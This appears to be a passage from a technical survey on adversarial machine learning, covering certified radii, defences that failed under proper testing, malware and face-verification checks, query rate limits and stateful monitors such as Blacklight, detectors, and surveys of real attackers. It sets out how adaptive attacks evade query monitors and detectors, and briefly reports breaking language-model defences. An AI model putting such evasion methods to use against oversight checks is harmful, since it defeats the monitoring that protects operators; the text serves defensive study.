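The designer makes many copies of the input and adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels every copy, and the system returns the label with the most votes. If the leading class would win a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, no change with an L2 norm below

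R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another class win. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. R is the certified radius. A more general version uses the runner-up's share as well:

R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

The formula follows from the worst arrangement of the classes, in which a flat boundary separates the leading class from the others. If the input is a distance d from that boundary, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives the radius.

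Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the classifier labels 930 of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign". These copies are only a sample, so the designer calculates a lower limit for p, which is about 0.90 at 99.9% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

That protection depends on how the attacker distributes her changes. She could change one pixel value by 163 levels out of 255 without affecting the vote. But if she spreads the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, the guarantee covers only 0.42 of a level per value, whereas the L∞ attacks described above change every value by 4 or 8 levels. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) makes the same criticism of certificates in general, that their radii are typically smaller than changes people can't see.

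With 1,000 copies and this much noise, the radius can't exceed 1.23, because even if all the copies agreed, the cautious estimate of p would be 99.3%. Using more copies would raise that limit slowly and take more computation. Adding more noise would raise it faster but make the pictures harder to classify. According to NIST, more recent work adds a pre-trained diffusion model, a network that removes noise from pictures. NIST also notes that smoothing works on collections as large as ImageNet, but usually certifies only some of the test pictures.

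The certificate guarantees only that the vote will not change within this radius, apart from the small statistical risk the designer accepted. The answer may still be wrong. A sticker, a slight rotation or a shift of one pixel usually changes the picture by far more than the radius. The certificate covers only what happens after the system adds the noise, so it offers no protection against the image-scaling attack described earlier. It also assumes that the attacker had no influence on training. Because it applies to the vote, a designer who saves time by running the classifier once, without noise, has no guarantee.

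### How other defences failed

NIST counts adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the three kinds of defence that have held up against evasion. Formal verification proves properties of a network mathematically, which takes a lot of computation. Many other defences appeared to work better than these three until researchers tested them properly.

Defensive distillation was an influential early example. A network computes a score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. In this defence, the designer divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them, and trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities. She leaves out the division when the network is in use. Suppose the temperature is 20 and the correct class's score is 200 higher than the wrong class's. During training, division reduces the lead to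 10, and the wrong class gets a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. In use, it gets e⁻²⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero at ordinary precision.

The gradient of the usual loss is then also zero, so an attack that follows it cannot make progress. But the boundary between the classes remains. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence with an attack that could use the class scores before they were converted into probabilities, where the gradient was still usable. They also bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

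In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that seven relied on masked gradients and that the researchers circumvented all seven. One of their techniques handles steps that have no usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attacker applies the rounding when computing the network's output, but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This gives an inexact gradient that is still accurate enough to guide the attack.

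Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke the thirteen defences discussed in the section on security evaluation. With the earlier failures, including the ten detection methods, that makes thirty in three papers. Automatic testing found more failures. In RobustBench's late-2020 ranking, four published defences had robust accuracies below 2%, including one from a major computer-vision conference and one from ICLR.

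Researchers have since begun checking for masked gradients more routinely. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that only estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs. With less information, the second attack should do worse than PGD. It did worse against almost all the classifiers tested but better against one type, which exposed a misleading gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a classifier that reads marks on ballot papers was still right 16% of the time when the attack could change the picture without limit, which should have made it wrong every time. The researchers attributed this to masked gradients and then refined a different attack, APGD.

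Masked gradients also complicate the current record. Amini and colleagues took a finished, adversarially trained network and inserted a step that removes small variations in its internal features. For each group of features, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation s over the training data, and chose a small number α. The step replaces a value *a* with

μ if |*a* − μ| ≤ α · s, and leaves it unchanged otherwise

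If μ is 0.5, s is 0.4 and α is 0.25, every value between 0.4 and 0.6 becomes 0.5. The idea is that variations this close to the mean carry little information about the picture, but an attacker can exploit them. The step also makes the gradient zero for those values, and Amini and colleagues accept that this masking could explain some of the improvement against white-box attacks.

The developers have evidence that it doesn't explain everything. Attacks that don't use gradients were also less successful against the modified network, and an attack designed with full knowledge of the added step lowered its robust accuracy only slightly. But the developers ran these tests themselves, and the field's history is a good reason to wait for independent ones. Until then, the unmodified network's 73.71% is the safer figure for what adversarial training has achieved.

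Researchers have continued to test defences too gently on newer systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 well-known defences for language models, with attack success rates above 90% in most cases, although the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

NIST calls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy inherent. To illustrate the theoretical argument, suppose the outline of a traffic sign identifies it 90% of the time, and the attacker can't disguise the outline with any allowed change. A thousand faint details of texture together identify the sign 99% of the time, but the attacker can alter all of them. A classifier that relies on texture gets 99% of ordinary pictures right and almost none under attack, while one that relies on the outline gets 90% right in both cases. Better training can't produce a classifier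 that is both 99% accurate and robust, because the extra accuracy comes from details the attacker controls.

It is harder to say whether real pictures are like this. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench with undefended ones, and in 90 cases he found a published result for the same network design. On unaltered pictures, the robust classifiers were less accurate on average, by 4.0 percentage points for those built to resist L2 changes on CIFAR-10, 7.9 for L∞ changes on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. He argues that papers on robustness hide this loss of accuracy by leaving out the comparison with undefended classifiers.

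The other side can point to gains in both robust and clean accuracy as evidence that the two don't always move in opposite directions. Between Madry and colleagues' network and the current leader, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 31 points and clean accuracy by more than 6. In Bunzel's own figures for ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust classifiers rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. People are another counterexample, since they classify ordinary photographs well and most adversarial examples don't fool them.

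Much of the disagreement over how much accuracy is lost by making a classifier robust comes from the choice of comparison. The current CIFAR-10 leader is about 6 points less accurate than the best undefended classifier, which scores 99.5%, but only about 1 point less accurate than the undefended network in the RobustBench table. Neither gap measures the effect of robustness alone, because the 99.5% classifier has a different design and the undefended network in the table was not trained on the leader's 300 million extra pictures. A fair test would train the leader's network on the same pictures without attacks. The progress since 2018 therefore shows that early defended networks were worse than they had to be, but not that a classifier can be made robust without losing any accuracy.

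The difference between losing 1 point of clean accuracy and losing 6 can change which classifier a designer should choose. Suppose every error is equally harmful, and an undefended classifier fails on every attacked input while a robust one gets 75% of them right. If the robust classifier is 1 point less accurate on clean inputs, it makes fewer errors overall once more than about 1.3% of inputs are attacks. If it is 6 points less accurate, the threshold is about 7%.

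Some researchers combine robust and ordinary networks to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. One such mixture has the highest clean accuracy, about 95.2%, of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers in Bunzel's L∞ list. In *Divided We Fall*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) combined nine networks, one first trained on unaltered pictures, four on one-step attacks and four on PGD. Another component sets the weight of each network for each picture. They report clean accuracy above 90% and better robustness than earlier mixtures. They attacked the whole system and not just its parts, which is the right way to test an ensemble, but they used only one-step attacks and versions of PGD. A designer should ask for results from AutoAttack and from an outside team before relying on this defence.

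### Attacks the designer did not train on

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist the kinds of changes that the attack used in training can make. The L∞-trained classifier in the section on security evaluation got 66.7% of pictures right under L∞ attack and 7.8% under L1 attack, where the attacker can make large changes to a few values. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points for ten robust classifiers when the test takes the worst result over several norms.

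The linear classifiers at the start of this section suggest why. The best defence against faint changes everywhere is a small total weight, which training can achieve by relying on a few strong features. But an attacker who can make a handful of large changes can then target those few features, and a designer facing her would want the weight spread evenly. Neural networks are more complicated, but the same conflict can arise in them, so training harder against one attacker may help another.

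The transfer isn't always this poor. Amini and colleagues found that their added step also made L∞-trained networks more robust to L2 attacks. L2 and L∞ attackers can both spread small changes over a picture, so a defence against one might also work against the other. A designer has less reason to expect it to help against stickers, rotation or a change in lighting. *Position* (2025) criticises defences in general for responding to specific attacks and typically giving no resistance to different ones.

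The designer can include several kinds of change in the inner attack, which then looks for the worst of them. Each training step then requires more computation, and the network has to learn to resist all of these changes with the same capacity. The training also covers only the attacks she has thought of. Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on any particular attack method, but its guarantee holds only for small L2 changes.

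### Malware detectors

The RobustBench figures all come from photographs, so they are a poor guide to how well adversarial training works for malware. The inner attack is easy on a picture because following the gradient produces another valid picture. With malware, the designer has to produce an altered program that still runs. Pierazzi and colleagues' software usually took less than 100 seconds to do this for each app. At 100 seconds, attacking 10,000 malicious apps once would take one computer more than eleven days, and adversarial training repeats the attack on every pass through the data.

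The designer can save time by attacking the feature values instead. NIST describes two projects, on network traffic and phishing, which found that attacks designed for continuous data such as pictures produced impossible examples. A detector that resists all such examples also resists every real program within the same limits, so training on them needn't harm security. But the detector may lose accuracy by learning to resist programs that nobody could write, and it can still fail against real malware if the limits leave out the by-products of real changes.

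The failure of Sec-SVM, the Android detector with evenly spread weights, shows the danger of underestimating how many features an attacker can change. An adversarially trained detector would have the same problem if the attack used in training could change only 20 features and a real attacker could change 900.

A designer can also choose a model that makes a common attack impossible. Malware authors often hide their programs by adding harmless content, which works only if some features lower the malware score. If the model has no negative weights, added content can never lower the score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* defines this kind of guarantee, which here holds for an attacker who can only add content.

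Setting the weights of the good words to zero can make the spam filter with even weights block legitimate messages. With the original weights, an invitation containing "free" and "meeting" scores 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.0 = −1.0 and gets through. With the good words' weights at zero, it scores 0.5 and the filter blocks it. The designer could raise the threshold to let such messages through, but that would also let through some spam. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a spammer who misspells "free" or a malware author who encrypts the strings that identified her program as malware, because both remove features instead of adding them.

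## What protection can be added once the system is running?

Even the best robust classifiers fail on a substantial share of attacked inputs, and a designer may not be able to retrain a model she has bought. She can still add controls around the classifier, starting at the sensor.

### Checking the face and the camera

The liveness check in a face verification system, which is meant to stop fakes such as printed photographs, can be active or passive. An active check asks the user to turn her head or blink, while a passive one looks for signs of paper or a screen, such as flicker or missing depth. Active checks take longer than passive ones and shut out people who can't make the movement. Passive checks may reject genuine users in poor light.

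The international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, distinguishes the share of fakes accepted as live people from the share of live people rejected as fakes. The tester calculates the first rate for each kind of fake, because an attacker will choose whichever works best. If a check accepts 1% of paper photographs, 2% of screens and 20% of silicone masks, the figure that matters is 20%, not the average. In 2017, NIST's guidelines on digital authentication recommended stopping at least 90% of attacks of each type. Even if a check stops all 150 attempts with one kind of mask, that mask's true success rate could still be as high as 2%, at 95% confidence.

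A liveness check may not stop an injected live face swap, because the swapped face moves when the attacker does. In 2024, the European standards body CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defences against injection. These defences check for virtual camera software or require the phone's hardware to sign each picture. They can reject honest users with old phones or unusual webcams. They also run partly on a device that the attacker owns, so tests should include attempts to hide the virtual camera.

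The designer could instead look for traces of AI generation in the picture. *RAID* (2025) found that detectors of AI-generated images were generally not robust to attack. Attacks prepared on one CLIP-based detector fooled another at least 77.6% of the time. The test used still images rather than video from identity checks, but it gives little reason to rely on such a detector alone.

### Using more than one sensor

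A second sensor helps only if an attacker can no longer get in by fooling the first. The face and fingerprint system described earlier didn't prevent this because it multiplied the two likelihood ratios, so an impostor's perfect fake fingerprint could outweigh the mismatch in her face.

The designer can also require each ratio to be at least 1. The system then rejects the impostor because of her face, however high her finger scores. It also rejects more genuine users. If each check alone rejects 3% of them and the errors are independent, requiring both rejects 5.9%.

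The sensors must also fail for different reasons. If a phone app collects both a face and a voice, an attacker who controls the phone controls both channels. In a car, a laser scanner can confirm that a sign is octagonal but can't read a printed speed limit, so it is more useful for checking stop signs than speed limits. A map can supply the expected limit, but it will be wrong at new roadworks. The designer has to decide in advance what the car does when its sources disagree.

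### Limiting questions and answers

An attacker who can query the system needs two things from it, enough queries and informative answers. The designer can ration both.

Returning a label instead of a score removes the easiest way to estimate a gradient. However, honest users can no longer see how sure the system was, and analysts can't deal with the most suspicious files first. Rounding the scores or adding noise to them affects users less. But attacks that use only labels still work, though they usually need more queries. Adding noise to explanations has also worked poorly. In one attack reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, simple changes to the explanations altered the stolen model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points.

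Rate limits prevent an attacker from sending unlimited queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reports that, on undefended classifiers, one label-only attack needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries and another needed 30,000 to 35,000. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, the first attack would take at least 200 days from one account, but only a little over a day from 200 accounts.

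Some attacks are much quicker. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that bans accounts for sending too many similar pictures. On small photographs, a label-only attack called SurFree needed an average of 146 queries and three accounts. The slowest of the six attacks tested needed 21 accounts. Fenaux and colleagues had argued that rate limits largely deal with query-based attacks. That is plausible where accounts are hard to obtain, as at a bank that checks identities, but much less so where anyone with an email address can register. A strict limit also restricts legitimate companies that scan thousands of files a day, so the designer may need to set a separate limit for verified customers.

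### Looking for similar queries

Most defences judge each input on its own. But an attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many slightly different versions of one picture, and the series can reveal the attack even if no single query does. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries to catch the search in progress. The same method can catch some attempts to copy a model, such as Papernot and colleagues' attack, which makes each new query by altering an earlier one.

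Chen and colleagues' detector kept a separate history for each account, so an attacker could evade it by spreading queries over several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a system that compares every query with earlier ones from all users. The system rounds pixel values in steps of 50, so that 103 and 108 become the same number. It then divides the image into segments, computes a hash of each, and keeps 50 hashes as a fingerprint. If about half of these hashes match those of an earlier query, the system rejects the new query.

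In Feng and colleagues' tests, Blacklight stopped all six standard attacks completely. The researchers then adapted the attacks to use the system's refusals as information. The attacker first sends altered copies of a picture and adjusts the size of the changes until the system rarely refuses. She then searches with changes of that size, and if the system refuses a query, she draws another at random. She doesn't need to know which monitor is running, or whether there is one.

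The table shows how often each adapted attack succeeded against Blacklight on 100 pictures, and the average number of queries used in successful attempts. The standard versions of these attacks all had a 0% success rate.

| Attack | Answer it needs | Small photographs | Larger photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Score | 99% (1,540 queries) | 100% (10,551) |
| Square | Score | 93% (218) | 84% (173) |
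| HopSkipJump | Label | 82% (1,615) | 50% (27,620) |
| QEBA | Label | 98% (1,294) | 50% (37,924) |
| SurFree | Label | 81% (145) | 93% (1,006) |
| Boundary | Label | 98% (3,302) | 38% (4,262) |

The original 0% success rate was partly due to a weak test, in which the standard attacks stopped at the first refused query. When Feng and colleagues modified SurFree only to replace refused queries, without adjusting the size of its changes, it already succeeded on 79% of the small photographs.

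The table also gives a rough idea of how much protection hiding scores adds. NES, which uses scores, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, both aimed at a specific wrong label. On small photographs they needed about the same number of queries, but on larger ones HopSkipJump needed more than twice as many and succeeded half as often. The two attacks use different measures of the size of the change to the image, so the comparison isn't exact.

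Raising Blacklight's similarity threshold made the monitor stricter, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and false alarms on about a million ordinary pictures rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. When Blacklight ran together with a second monitor, attacks still succeeded between 63% and 95% of the time. If the monitor gives random answers instead of refusing, someone who sends the same picture twice may get a wrong label without changing a pixel. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, the monitor raised the cost of an attack by anywhere from less than $1 to about $18.

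Text monitoring may have the same weakness. Blacklight cut the success rate of a synonym-swapping attack on film reviews from 100% to 0%, but an adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed a fifth of the words on average, which might be too many for a spammer.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both the false alarms and the evasion to comparing queries in individual pairs, so Lee and colleagues examine a whole series instead. Their system first finds groups of similar queries, using some randomness to make its similarity measure harder to probe. It then checks whether the classifier's scores for these queries depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to be related. Stills from a security camera may look almost identical, but they aren't chosen in response to the classifier's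 answers.

They compared it with Blacklight on 100 series of each kind, using the larger photographs:

| Series of 50 queries | Blacklight flagged | Lee and colleagues' system flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 18 | 0 |
| Harmless noisy copies of one picture | 76 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 96 | 0 |

Blacklight's false alarms would make it nearly useless for a customer with a security camera. When Lee and colleagues tuned it to avoid them, it caught only 41 of 100 attacks.

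The evidence that their own system resists adaptive attacks is weaker. They ran two of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks against its first stage, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But both attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on small photographs, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%, so the re-run was probably weaker than the original. Results against the first stage also don't show how an attacker would deal with the second. She could, for example, choose a batch of queries before seeing any answers and send them in random order, so that the scores within the batch are less related.

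Another, simpler way past Blacklight is the label-only attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), which adds random noise to its search direction so that the fingerprints no longer match. No monitor of this kind can catch an adversarial example that the attacker prepared on a surrogate and submits only once. Monitoring is still worth having where queries or accounts cost real money, or where an alarm leads to an investigation, but it doesn't justify accepting a fragile classifier.

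### Detecting altered inputs and refusing to answer

A system can abstain, which means declining to classify an input that a detector flags as suspicious. The attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same input. Legitimate users need another route when the system wrongly refuses them, such as a human reviewer or a second photograph.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. Six were significantly less effective than believed against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker who knew about them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

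One of the ten detectors was a second network trained to separate altered pictures from ordinary ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of adversarial examples made by an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", and ran a normal attack to make that function output one of the ten digits. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the picture grew only from 2.05 to 2.31 in L2 norm. On small colour photographs, detectors of this type had to reject 40% of ordinary pictures to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker didn't know about them.

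Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why claims about detectors deserve suspicion. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every version of a picture *x* altered by up to a distance ε. One can then build a classifier that never rejects and correctly labels every version altered by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an altered picture *x′*, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of *x′* for a picture that the detector accepts, and returns that picture's label. Such a picture always exists, because the detector accepts the original *x*, which is within ε/2 of *x′*. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, so its label is correct.

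The search would take far too long in practice, so the argument doesn't rule out a useful detector, but it can be used to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. For example, a detector that is 90% robust to changes of 8/255 implies a classifier that is 90% robust to changes of 4/255, but the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that had been built, and later tests broke many of those 12 detectors.

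Recent detectors do better because their designers train them on attacks aimed at the detector itself. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. If the classifier labels a picture "ship" and the verifier gives that label a low probability, the system rejects the picture. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255 aimed at both networks, the system caught between 39% and 47% of successful attacks, depending on the dataset, while rejecting 5% of ordinary pictures. Older scores based on the classifier's confidence caught between 0% and 2.4% when attacked the same way. Under L2 attacks, which were not used to train the verifier, detection fell below 3% on two of the three datasets.

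That is progress in detection, but it isn't clear that it gives the designer a better defence than adversarial training. With its working thresholds on CIFAR-10, the system stopped about 43% of the attacks that fooled the classifier and still classified at least 87% of ordinary pictures correctly. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier of 2018 had 44% accuracy under attack at the same limit, and 87% on ordinary pictures. The attacks and networks differed, so the match is partly luck, but a designer who can retrain her classifier should still compare the verifier with adversarial training before adding it. The verifier is most clearly useful when she can't change the classifier.

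Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it can greatly overstate how well it works, as another recent detector shows. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares a picture with 70 general text descriptions and looks for unusual patterns in the similarities. The paper reports the probability that the detector gives an altered picture a higher suspicion score than an ordinary one, which would be 50% by guessing. On CIFAR-10, it was about 99% for attacks on the classifier alone and 77% to 82% for attacks that also targeted the detector. The full check takes 29 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 for a simple confidence score.

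Visible patches may be easier to detect than faint changes. *SpaNN* (2025) reports that making a patch stealthier weakened its effect on the system faster than it reduced the detector's ability to find it. The detector's developers designed this adaptive attack themselves, so the result needs an independent test.

### When almost every alarm is false

A detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how common attacks are. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each day it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the other 999,900 inputs), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

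In general, if a is the share of inputs that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = d · a / (d · a + f · (1 − a))

At one minute per alarm, reviewing them all would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one ordinary input in 11,000. A 90% detection rate is also optimistic. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught about 22% of the attacks on CIFAR-10, which would mean 22 real alarms a day among 10,000 false ones.

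The same detector would be excellent in front of a spam filter. If 100,000 of the million inputs are attacks, it gives 90,000 correct alarms and 9,000 false ones. So a designer needs to estimate how common attacks are before judging whether a detector is good enough.

The system's operator can also reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged inputs to a slower second check instead of blocking them. Suppose the first check flags 90 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary inputs. If the second check catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of ordinary inputs, 81 attacks and about 100 false alarms are still flagged. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an unusual, harmless input, such as a photograph taken through a dirty lens, may well trigger both.

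Counting alarms per account can help distinguish attackers from ordinary users. Suppose the detector flags 20% of an attacker's queries and 1% of everyone else's. An attacker who sends 200 queries sets off about 40 alarms, while an ordinary user who sends 20 almost never sets off five. A limit of five alarms would therefore separate them well, but it could also block a legitimate security camera whose similar pictures repeatedly trigger the detector. The limit would not stop an attacker who needs only one attempt.

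### Logging and review

The operator can only react to attacks she can reconstruct, so the log should hold the raw input, its source, the model version, the score and the decision. Feature values aren't enough, because a spam filter that stored only which words occurred can't later compute a new feature from the layout of old messages. But raw inputs are sensitive, particularly faces and private mail, so the operator has to limit who can see them and how long she keeps them.

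Reviewing alarms reveals false alarms but never the attacks that got through. Randomly checking accepted inputs doesn't help much when attacks are rare. In the example above, the detector misses 10 attacks a day among roughly 990,000 accepted inputs, so a reviewer who checks 1,000 of these at random each day will find one missed attack about every hundred days. The operator needs signals from outside the classifier, such as spam reports from users, payment disputes from customers, or a second scanner that gives a different result from the first.

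### Retraining and rollback

Once the operator has confirmed an attack, she can add it to the training data with the correct label. She should keep the old attacks in the data too, since Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer went back to an abandoned trick as soon as the filter no longer detected it.

Retraining on attacks makes the system vulnerable to poisoning again, because a spammer can get caught on purpose with messages full of words from legitimate mail. Frequent retraining on recent data reduces the number of messages she needs. In the earlier naive Bayes example, the attacker needed 700 messages to make "thesis" almost worthless in an archive of 10,000 spam messages. If the filter learns only from last week's 2,000, she needs about 140.

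The operator can lower this risk by filtering the new messages, training on them together with the old archive, and comparing the new model with the old one on trusted data before release.

Some problems will appear only after release, so the operator keeps the previous model ready, together with its thresholds and feature code. Rolling back takes minutes, while finding the cause may take days. However, rolling back exposes the system again to the attacks that the new model was trained to stop. If poisoned samples caused the fault, the operator also has to remove them before the next round of training, or the fault will return.

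### When speed beats strength

A weak classifier that the operator repairs quickly can let fewer attacks through than a strong one that never changes. Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 messages a day and uses the same trick for 30 days. A robust fixed filter stops 75% of them, so 7,500 get through. An ordinary filter stops none for the first two days, but then the operator retrains it and it stops 98%. It lets through 2,000 messages in the first two days and 560 in the other 28, a total of 2,560.

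The advantage disappears if the operator takes more than about seven days to react. It also disappears if the spammer changes her trick every two days, because the retrained filter is then always released too late and all 30,000 messages get through. The benefit depends on how quickly the operator can notice an attack and release a repair, compared with how quickly the attacker can find a new attack. A monitor or rate limit that slows her search can therefore help even if she always succeeds eventually.

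Responding to attacks after they are seen suits spam filtering because there is a lot of spam, users report it quickly, and one missed message does little harm. A bank may discover an impostor only weeks later, when the victim complains. The first successful attack using an altered stop sign may cause an accident, so the designer needs protection that works before anyone has seen the attack.

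## Do real attackers match the threat models?

Whether a monitor, a stricter query limit or a robust classifier is worthwhile depends on who attacks the system and how. Researchers have investigated this by asking practitioners what outsiders can access and by studying attacks on systems in use.

### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI models or their data in industry. The researchers recruited participants from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online communities for machine-learning engineers, and did not pay them. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions. About half of the participants (51.7%) had models in production. Seventy left some questions blank, but the researchers kept their answers, so most of the percentages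 below are shares of all 271.

In 32.8% of cases, third parties could query the model and see its outputs but had no access to its parameters or training data. In 25.1% they had no access at all, and in 7.4% they could submit inputs but not see the outputs. A quarter of the participants skipped at least one of the four questions about access. Among the 203 who answered all four, the first two shares rise to about 44% and 33%.

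White-box evasion requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs, and third parties had both in 4.1% of cases. The conditions for black-box evasion held in 34.6% of cases. If companies know about all the access outsiders have, these figures support Fenaux and colleagues' view that few attackers of real systems have full access.

Third parties could access the training data in only 6.6% of cases. But at least 42% of the participants who kept their training data private had taken some of it from public sources, and 10% had taken more than three quarters of it from such sources. Of all participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, which exposes them to the backdoors and easier transfer attacks described earlier.

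### Assumed and reported limits

Grosse and colleagues compared the participants' query limits with the number of queries that published attacks need, using existing surveys of the literature.

| Queries | Participants with this limit | Evasion papers needing this many | Model-stealing papers needing this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 16% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
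| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 16% | – | – |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research focuses on limits that are rare in practice, and recommend studying attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. The mismatch is smaller than this suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, and about 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit.

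The participants' security knowledge had no statistically significant correlation with the number of queries they allowed. Many of these query limits may therefore come from how a company sells its product rather than from security decisions, and could change with the next version.

Grosse and colleagues compared the share of training data that attackers alter in published papers on poisoning with the share that participants took from public sources.

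| Share of training data | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10 to 30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |

The last two figures for participants are upper limits because the questionnaire's categories did not match those in the papers. Another 20.7% gave no answer.

These shares of public data are a poor measure of the danger. A company may take half of its pictures from the web, but no single attacker controls half of the web. An attacker may not need that much control, since poisoning 0.01% of the training data was enough for Carlini and Terzis's backdoor. Papers in which the attacker alters 10 to 30% of the data assume an unusually powerful one, but a company with only 5% public data could still be vulnerable to a weaker attacker.

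The survey covers AI systems in general, not just recognition systems, and most participants worked for European or North American companies. Grosse and colleagues estimate a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation suits a random sample better than a group of volunteers. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) is more recent, but its survey covered only 12 experts, too few to update these percentages.

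### Blurred logos and layered defences

Attackers don't necessarily do everything their access allows. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly rely on simple tactics. The team included employees of Meta and two security companies, and based its argument partly on three case studies.

One case study describes how Facebook fights spam. The system checks for automated scripts, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for abnormal behaviour such as posting too fast. Only the fourth and last layer judges the content, and the deep networks that researchers usually attack are mostly used there. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer stopped her. Facebook may ban her, delete the post, ask her to prove she is human, or wait before acting. An attack like Papernot and colleagues', which needs many queries with clear answers,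 would be hard to carry out here. The case study gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the layers stop a determined attacker.

To learn what attackers actually send, the researchers studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector.

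The alterations were crude. The attackers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped the logo or other parts of the page on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Several pages combined these tricks. Many of the changes stopped text recognition from reading the page correctly, as the noise in image spam had done more than fifteen years earlier.

The sample probably leaves out the most successful attacks. The analysts received only pages that the detector had classified with low confidence, whereas a good adversarial example would be classified as harmless with high confidence. It is also hard to tell from a finished page whether its maker used a gradient or guessed. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)." The case study is good evidence that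 simple tricks cause trouble for a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that attackers use only simple tricks.

### What an attack costs

In the remaining case study, a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a phishing probability for every query. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

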